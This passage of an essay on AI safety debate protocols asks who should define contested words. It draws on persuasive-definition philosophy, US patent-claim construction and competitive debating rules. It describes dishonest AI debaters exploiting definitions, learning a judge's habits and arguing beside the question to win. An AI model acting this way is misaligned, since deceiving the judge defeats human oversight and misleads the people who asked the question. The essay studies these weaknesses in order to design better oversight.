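A speaker can also do the reverse and keep a word's description while changing how people feel about what it describes. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, for example, set out to move lust from the category of sin to that of virtue. A glossary entry can't prevent such a change, because it only fixes what a word describes.

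*Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1997) extends Stevenson's idea beyond ethics to any word whose tone can influence an argument. Aberdein quotes Aldous Huxley's joke about brewers' trade papers that praise "true temperance", by which they mean a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. But he doesn't think persuasive definitions are always wrong. For example, he accepts Gandhi's definition of victory, which requires that the defeated do not hate the victor afterwards. He also warns that without a good way to answer the charge of persuasive definition, people could use it to discredit reasonable arguments.

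The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed a test that allows a definition to settle borderline cases if it has a theory behind it, but not to reclassify clear ones. Aberdein objects that the definer's own theory can create the borderline cases. For example, a debater could call water with 8 units a borderline case because law and medicine disagree about it, then offer the legal definition to settle the matter.

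Under Aberdein's own test, the definer must make it clear that her definition depends on a theory, and explain why she uses the old word for the new meaning instead of a new word. Followers of Copernicus who redefined "planet" could answer the complaint that they were talking about something else by pointing at the planets, but nobody can point at safety in the same way. In a debate, "safe-1" is the new word, and the debater must defend the bridge claim to use the old word, "safe".

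ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from a French linguistics laboratory, objects that Stevenson treats only one of the two speakers as a persuader. Smith also uses a definition, the traditional one, which excludes Jones. The entry compares this to a disagreement between a teacher who grades homework for its content and a parent who wants his son's grade to reflect effort. The parent's definition suits one particular boy, but he may also have a point about education. So banning new definitions would give control to whichever debater benefits from the usual meaning, and sometimes that will be the dishonest one.

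### Six possible authors

The person who asked the question has the best claim to define its words, because only she knows whether she wants to drink the water or sue the owner. But she may never have thought about contaminants, and a dishonest debater could get the definition it needs with a leading question, such as "By safe, do you mean that the water meets the official standard?" Many people would say yes. The opponent should therefore have a chance to tell her what her answer implies, for example that water that harms people could count as safe. In training, the asker may be unavailable because she wrote the question long ago.

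The debater who makes a claim can explain what it meant and define technical terms that the asker never used, such as "displacement". But if that debater alone controls the definitions, it can choose ones that help it win, as in the misleading answer about the well.

The opponent has the strongest motive to find an unclear word and a good idea of where it matters. But if the opponent's reading is final, a dishonest opponent can choose one that hardly any claim could meet. For example, if the opponent defines "safe" as entirely free of the contaminant, a debater who correctly says that water with 3 units is safe will lose.

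If the judge writes the definitions, she understands them, and neither debater can word them to suit its own case. However, the judge knows less than the debaters, and may not realise that a word such as "iceberg" needs a definition until the debate has gone wrong. Debaters who train against the same judge could learn which definitions she tends to choose and build their arguments around them. A judge might also favour the definition that supports the answer she already prefers, so it would be better for her to rule on a definition before hearing the arguments that rely on it.

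A neutral third party avoids that last problem. OpenAI's "question-definer" was impartial because they saw neither the debate nor the answer, but someone who sees neither can't tell what depends on a ruling. A debater could ask whether official limits are a reasonable standard for drinking water, get a sensible yes, and present it to the judge as a ruling about this well. If the third party is an AI model, debaters could also learn its habits, and a model trained similarly to the debaters may have the same blind spots.

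Finally, the debaters could agree on definitions. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither should accept a definition it expects to hurt its case. But the right to refuse only protects a debater who looks far enough ahead. The honest side in the prime-number debate could easily have agreed to the phrase "between 5 and 10", which looks harmless. A dishonest debater could also reject every proposal to use up time, so the debate needs a fallback. And two experts might settle on a technical meaning that is fair to both but isn't what the asker had in mind.

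### Inventors, rivals and judges

US patent law divides control of definitions among several people. A patent ends with numbered claims that state what the inventor has exclusive rights to. Patent owners have a reason to want a word in those claims to mean two things.

Suppose someone patents a lunchbox with a "lid" and sues a competitor whose lunchbox closes with plastic film. To win, the owner needs "lid" to include film. But another company was selling film-covered lunchboxes before the owner applied for the patent, so the owner also needs "lid" to mean only a rigid cover, because otherwise the invention wasn't new and the patent is invalid. Using both readings is the X1/X2 exploit, and US courts stop it by applying the same reading to infringement and validity. The owner therefore loses the lawsuit under either reading, because the patent is invalid if "lid" includes film and the competitor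 hasn't infringed it if "lid" doesn't.

Inventors may define their own terms in a patent, and judges hold them to those definitions. Alnylam's patents defined "branched alkyl", a type of chemical group, as one in which a carbon atom is attached to at least three other carbon atoms. In its case against Moderna, Alnylam argued for a broader meaning. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held Alnylam to its definition in 2025. *Federal Circuit Year in Review 2025* (2026), a survey by the law firm Knobbe Martens, includes the case.

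If the parties disagree about what a word means, each submits the reading it wants and the judge decides. Juries used to do this, but according to Schwartz's *Pre-Markman Reversal Rates*, the courts' decisions in *Markman v. Westview Instruments* gave the job to judges, partly to make the results more stable and predictable. *Footnote 17*, a critical essay written almost a decade later, quotes Judge Mayer's complaint that the appeals court's ruling "eviscerates the role of the jury". Debate has a similar problem, because whoever defines "safe" may settle most of what the judge is supposed to decide.

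In *Phillips v. AWH Corp.* (2005), the Federal Circuit said that judges should read a word in a patent as someone skilled in the field would have understood it at the time of the invention, in the context of the whole patent. Dictionaries can help, but they count for less than the patent itself. Patently-O's *Federal Circuit’s Top Precedents (2025)* ranks *Phillips* first among the precedents the court cited that year. A debate judge who followed *Phillips* would read the neighbouring claims before ruling on a word. In the prime-number debate, she would have seen from those claims that the dishonest debater had already counted 5.

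In *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems* (2008), the parties disagreed about the scope of "only if", but the trial judge declined to interpret the phrase, saying its meaning was well understood. The Federal Circuit held that when the parties have a real dispute about the scope of a term, the court must resolve it. This rule would be useful in debate because hardly anyone would think to put "only if" in a glossary. A dishonest debater could abuse it by disputing every word, but the judge could first ask how the choice of reading would affect the verdict.

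Even with full written arguments from both sides, judges often disagree about meaning. Schwartz reports that the Federal Circuit's reversal rate for rulings on the meaning of patent claims has ranged from 20 to 45 percent, and Anderson and Menell (2013), in *Informal Deference*, put its peak above 40%. More recent figures cover all patent disputes, not only those about meaning. Bagatell (2025), in *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2024*, found that the court fully affirmed 73% of the district court decisions it reviewed that year, up from 57% two years earlier, and fully reversed or vacated 20%. The overall affirmance rate for patent appeals fell again in 2025, which Bagatell, in *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2025*, attributes mainly to more mixed decisions.

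These rates don't measure how often judges misread words in general. Most patent cases settle, and the parties are more likely to settle when the meaning is clear, so the cases that reach the appeals court are unusually hard. Debates may be skewed in the same way, because a debater in trouble will look for the most disputable word.

The reversal rate also depends on how freely an appeals court can disagree with the trial judge. The Federal Circuit used to decide the meaning of a patent claim afresh. Managing IP's *Supreme Court overhauls Federal Circuit’s standard of claim construction review* reports on *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), which now requires the court to accept the trial judge's factual findings, such as what experts in the field understood a word to mean, unless they are clearly wrong. The court still decides for itself what the patent means. A debate could separate the two questions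 similarly. The debaters would argue about how chemists use a word as they would about any other fact, and the judge would then decide whether the asker meant the same thing.

A debate protocol could put a disputed definition to several judges who can't see one another's answers, without needing an appeals court. If the judges disagree, the word is probably too unclear to support a verdict without more explanation.

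Patent law suggests a way to divide control over definitions in a debate. The asker would control the words of the question as far as she can explain them. Each debater would define the new terms in its own claims, the opponent could propose a different reading, and the judge would rule on any dispute before the debate continued. The main weakness is that the judge would have to choose between readings of a subject she doesn't understand well. Patent judges have the same difficulty with chemistry and electronics, but they can hear from experts and take months over a decision.

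Another difference is that inventors often write their definitions before they know what a competitor will sell, while a debater knows exactly what it has to prove. A protocol could put debaters in the inventor's position by having them write the glossary before they learn which answer they will defend. This would be easier with AI systems than with people, since the same model can take either side. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes rerunning a debate with the sides swapped to counter biases in the models. Researchers could also keep the sides the same and swap the glossaries. If the verdict changed, they would have good reason to suspect that the definitions had decided it.

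### Defining the motion

In competitive debating, one side often defines the topic and the other may object. Under the traditional rules of the World Universities Debating Championship, the first speaker for the proposition defines the motion. The definition must have a clear and logical link to the motion and must not be self-proving. For example, a team arguing for a ban on dangerous sports can't define "dangerous" as "so harmful that the government ought to ban it". The first speaker for the opposition may challenge a definition that breaks these rules, but must offer a replacement and show why the original was unreasonable.

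These rules would stop crude definitions but probably not the one in the well example. The legal limit is obviously connected to safety, and the claim that the water is below it isn't self-proving, because somebody has to test the water. The rules are meant to give both teams a fair debate, but two debaters could argue fairly about the measurement and the family could still get the wrong answer.

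American policy debate has an argument called topicality. The organisers announce a resolution in advance, and the affirmative team proposes a plan that is supposed to be an example of it. If the negative team thinks the plan falls outside the resolution, it offers a definition of the disputed word, explains why the plan doesn't fit, and argues that its definition would lead to better debates. If the judge agrees, the affirmative traditionally loses the round, however good its plan is.

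This penalty discourages teams from stretching words, but it also invites abuse. The negative can challenge a plan that is clearly on topic, make the affirmative use part of a timed speech to reply, and then drop the argument, usually without penalty. An AI debate protocol could penalize failed challenges, though too harsh a penalty would deter honest ones. The judge's standard is also a problem, because the definition that makes for the best debate gives both teams plenty to argue about but may not match what the asker wanted to know.

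### Former debaters disagree

People who have used such rules disagree about whether they would work for AI. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, whose author spent three years in high-school policy debate, recommends competitive formats as ready-made protocols. Debaters have refined these formats over decades against opponents who exploit the rules, and AI debaters are now exploiting the rules of their own protocols. Cross-examination, for example, lets debaters argue about the framing and the criteria the judge should use.

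David Africa, who won the world's biggest debating tournament and chaired the judges in its final the following year, replied that we can learn more from competitive debating about how AI debate could fail than about its potential. Debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" and speak very quickly because judges reward these habits, and Africa has seen something similar in experiments with AI. AI debaters can also train against copies of themselves. Giving the sides different roles and rules makes this training harder to analyse and may reduce its benefits, which is a reason to be careful with any rule that lets only one side define the question.

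Another former debater, who posts as ethanelasky and now works on AI debate, thinks further study of human formats would be of limited use. According to this commenter, the only rules left in the most competitive formats are two sides, fixed speaking times and a resolution, and debaters often don't debate the resolution. If so, judges could stop enforcing a rule about definitions even while it remained on paper.

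The commenter also pointed out that human debaters must present their whole case in their opening speeches, while AI debate is supposed to explore trees too large to write out. Requiring complete opening arguments would limit debate to a class of problems called MA, where a checker that can make random choices verifies a single written proof. A glossary written entirely at the start has a similar limitation, because debaters can only define the words they expect to need.

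The post's author conceded that topicality discussions in policy debate are "ridiculous", but still thought the format was a useful reference and suggested comparing it with a simpler protocol. Nobody in the exchange presented results, and most of the criticism was about the style, speed and structure of debates, so it doesn't show that the right to challenge a definition would fail in AI debate. The remark about debaters ignoring the resolution is the most worrying for definitions, since a system trained to win might also learn to do so by arguing about something other than the question.

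### Testing at the stricter level

For some vague terms, nobody has to choose a definition. In one proposal, each debater names the level of precision at which its conclusion holds, and the judge tests the more demanding level.

Suppose a judge has the blueprint of a submarine and wants to know whether it will be watertight at a depth of one kilometre. She trusts a physics simulation, but the result can depend on its resolution, and running it at one nanometre would take ten thousand years. If the simulation only has to be "fine enough", a debater could dismiss any inconvenient result as too coarse. To prevent this, both debaters commit to a claim in advance. One says that every simulation at 1 centimetre or finer will show that the submarine is watertight. The other says that every simulation at 1 millimetre or finer will show that it isn't. The judge runs the simulation at 1 millimetre,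 which both claims cover, so the result will contradict one of them.

Both commitments cover that resolution and predict opposite results, so at least one debater must be wrong. Neither can complain that the test was too coarse, because one chose the resolution and the other claimed to be right at every resolution finer than 1 centimetre. If even this simulation would take too long, the debaters can argue about its result in an ordinary debate tree.

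A debater who expects to lose could still specify a resolution so fine that nobody can run the simulation or even debate it. The proposal doesn't settle the details of the incentives. Debaters could pay for the tests they demand, or the judge could set a limit beforehand, but an honest debater may sometimes need an expensive test.

The method depends on a scale on which stricter tests give more trustworthy answers, such as the number of water samples taken from the village well. One debater might say that the average of 20 or more samples will be below 10 units, and the other that the average of 100 or more will be above 10 units. The judge would then order 100 samples.

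Unlike a finer simulation, a lower threshold for "safe" isn't more accurate. Suppose everyone accepts that the water has 8 units. One debater says it is safe under any threshold of 9 or more, and the other says it is unsafe under any threshold of 5 or less. Both are right, and no measurement can refute either, because the ranges don't overlap. If the judge always applied the stricter threshold, a debater could make water with 3 units count as unsafe just by proposing a threshold of 1. The judge would still need to find out which threshold matters to the people who drink the water.
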